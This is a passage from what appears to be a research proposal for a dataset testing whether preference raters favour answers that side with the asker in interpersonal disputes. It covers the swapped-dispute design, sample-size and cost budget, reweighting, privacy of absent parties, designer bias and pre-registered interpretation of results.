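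Suppose 70% of impartial raters prefer a split by days, which favours the flatmate who is often away, no matter who asks. Raters then side with the asker 70% of the time when that flatmate asks and 30% of the time when the other one does, an average of 50%. Now suppose raters choose the split by days 80% of the time when it helps the asker and 60% of the time when it doesn't. They side with the asker 80% and 40% of the time, an average of 60%. Averaging over both askers cancels out the merits of the two proposals, so the 10 points above 50% reflect a preference for whoever is asking.

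In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues used a similar pairing. With help from GPT-4 Turbo, they created a dataset of over 20,000 examples in which the better of two answers depends entirely on added context. In one example, a student asks for an essay about pineapple on pizza and needs verified facts about food if it is for a nutrition class, but the economic impact if it is for a business competition. Without the context, a reward model picked the right answer 51.0% of the time, which is close to chance. A model they trained to use context reached 98.5%. In the electricity dispute, the added context would be who is asking, which shouldn't affect an impartial rater's choice.

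In some requests, the user and the absent party can't swap places. The next employer wouldn't ask the manager's assistant for a reference letter, and a dog can't ask for anything. Those requests would still show how roles affect judgement, but it's harder to separate partiality from the merits with them.

For some disputes, the dataset could also include a version told by each person in their own words, as in *ASIDE*. If raters side with the asker only in those versions, they may be believing a one-sided story rather than giving the asker's interests extra weight.

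### A budget

Suppose 55% of askers and 50% of observers choose the asker-leaning answer. A test at the 5% significance level needs about 1,568 independent judgements from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this gap of 5 percentage points.

The judgements won't be independent, because each rater judges 20 conflict requests and each request gets five judgements from the same group. If the correlation is 0.03 between one person's judgements and 0.10 between judgements of the same request, the required number of judgements is multiplied by about 1 + 19 × 0.03 + 4 × 0.10 = 1.97.

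| Item | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judgements per group | 7.84 × 0.5 / 0.05² | 1,568 |
| After allowing for correlation | 1,568 × 1.97 | About 3,090 |
| Conflict requests, rounded up | 3,200 / 5 | 640 |
| Controls | One for every four conflict requests | 160 |
| Judgements per prompt | 5 from each group, but 10 from observers | 25 |
| Total judgements | 800 × 25 | 20,000 |
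| Raters, at 25 judgements each | 20,000 / 25 | 800 |

Half of the 640 conflict requests would come from 160 disputes with two versions each, and no rater would see both versions of a dispute. Using ten observers per prompt instead of five would make it easier to establish that there is no partiality. If observers are impartial, the 95% interval for the swapped disputes would have about a 94% chance of falling entirely between 45% and 55% with ten observers per prompt, compared with about 74% with five.

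At three minutes per judgement, the rating would take 1,000 hours and cost $15,000 at $15 an hour. Writing the pairs could easily cost more, because if only half the drafts pass the blind check, the team must write 1,600 pairs and have five checkers assess each one, which adds 8,000 assessments.

The correlations are guesses that should be replaced with measured values from a pilot study. If the correlation between one person's judgements were 0.10 instead of 0.03, the smallest detectable gap between two groups of 3,200 judgements would grow from about 5 points to 6.4. Recruiting more raters and giving each one fewer pairs would then help.

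If 640 conflict requests are spread over the 36 combinations of features, each combination has about 18, not many more than each cell in SycoDrift. That is enough to compare serious stakes with minor ones across the dataset, but not to report a result for a single combination, such as serious disputes between colleagues over something the prompt doesn't mention.

### Correcting for the unusual mix

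A dataset made up mostly of conflict requests doesn't resemble ordinary use, and its proportions of minor and serious conflicts can also differ from those in real use. Suppose half of its conflict requests have serious stakes, compared with 10% in real use. If raters choose the answer that leans toward the asker in 60% of minor conflicts and 45% of serious ones, they choose it in 52.5% of the dataset's conflicts. In real use, the rate would be 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 45% = 58.5%.

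To correct the average, researchers can weight the judgements, as Pinterest does with its samples. Here, minor disputes get a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and serious ones 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Weighting reduces precision, so 100 weighted judgements are only about as informative as 61 equally weighted ones.

Nobody has published what share of real requests involves each kind of dispute. Querying a company's logs, as in Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers, could provide rough estimates. Until then, separate results for each kind of dispute would be more useful than a single average. Weighting also can't make up for a kind of dispute that the dataset leaves out.

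### Privacy of the people described

The flatmates and former employees in these requests take no part in the research, and a user's consent doesn't cover them. *Trust No Bot* (2024) found personal and sensitive information in WildChat, whose users had consented to the collection of their conversations.

*IDP-Bench* (2026) calls this problem interdependent privacy and cites the Cambridge Analytica scandal as an example. People who agreed to take a survey gave the company access to data about their Facebook friends, who had not agreed to this. The paper also describes a framework by Kamleitner and Mitchell, in which people must notice that they are sharing data, recognise that others have a stake in it and then act responsibly. A form for contributors could follow these steps by asking who else the story describes and whether that person would object.

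Removing names is a start, though not all developers do it. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) examined the policies of six AI developers, all of which train on users' chats. Only Microsoft's policy described first removing specific kinds of personal data, such as names, phone numbers and addresses. Even without his name, the former employee in the reference-letter example would be recognisable to his colleagues from the two written warnings and the job he applied for. Fictional versions that change the job, the setting and the details of the dispute are safer to release, and the team could delete the originals.

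Asking both people for their accounts requires consent from both, and it can affect the dispute. One participant in *ASIDE* said of the process that "suddenly it felt like a third party had entered". A contributor might also start a quarrel by telling her flatmate that she has described them to researchers. People should be able to submit a one-sided account without anyone contacting the other person.

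### Whose morality the dataset would contain

The designers decide which requests are legitimate, which effects count and how far the answers differ, so they could easily build their own views into the dataset. If every asker were a tenant and every absent party a landlord, raters might choose the answer that favours the asker only because they sympathise with tenants.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists further choices, including who annotates, how to word their instructions, how to check their work, and whether to preserve their disagreements or average them out. Developers' technical reports often justify these choices only partly or not at all. Weidinger and colleagues argue that developers shouldn't simply encode their own moral beliefs, which is partly why they studied a fair procedure for choosing principles.

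The design addresses part of the objection because the dataset wouldn't label either answer as correct. People who disagree about what the manager owes the next employer can still agree on which letter protects that employer better. Having each person in the dispute ask in turn also reduces the influence of the designers' sympathies.

But swapping can't help the team choose which disputes to include. Some people think a shelter's future residents have a claim on a neighbour who objects to it, while others think her request concerns only her right to object. Writers with different moral and political views could propose and reject prompts, and the team could publish the rejected ones with reasons. Raters in the absent party's role could also report when neither answer reflects what they would want.

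### Deciding in advance what would count

Before collecting any judgements, the researchers should publish how they will interpret the main results. For example, they could treat anything within 5 points of an even split as too small to matter:

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| In swapped disputes, observers side with the asker more than 55% of the time, with the whole 95% interval above 55% | Strong evidence that uninvolved raters reward partiality |
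| The interval lies above 50% but includes 55% or lower values | Evidence of partiality, possibly too weak to matter |
| The interval includes 50% and lies entirely between 45% and 55% | Evidence against partiality large enough to matter among observers |
| Observers meet that standard, but askers side with themselves well above 55% of the time | Ratings from users reward partiality, while ratings from hired observers do not |
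| The interval includes both 50% and values outside 45–55% | No conclusion |
| All groups, including the absent parties, prefer the asker-leaning answer in requests that can't be swapped | The answer may simply be better, or the contrast too weak |
| Roles produce similar gaps in the controls | The gaps can't be attributed to conflicting interests |

The same plan should include a rule for excluding disputes. Otherwise, after seeing the votes, the team might drop disputes in which raters sided with an unpleasant asker, justifying the removal by saying the request was never legitimate.
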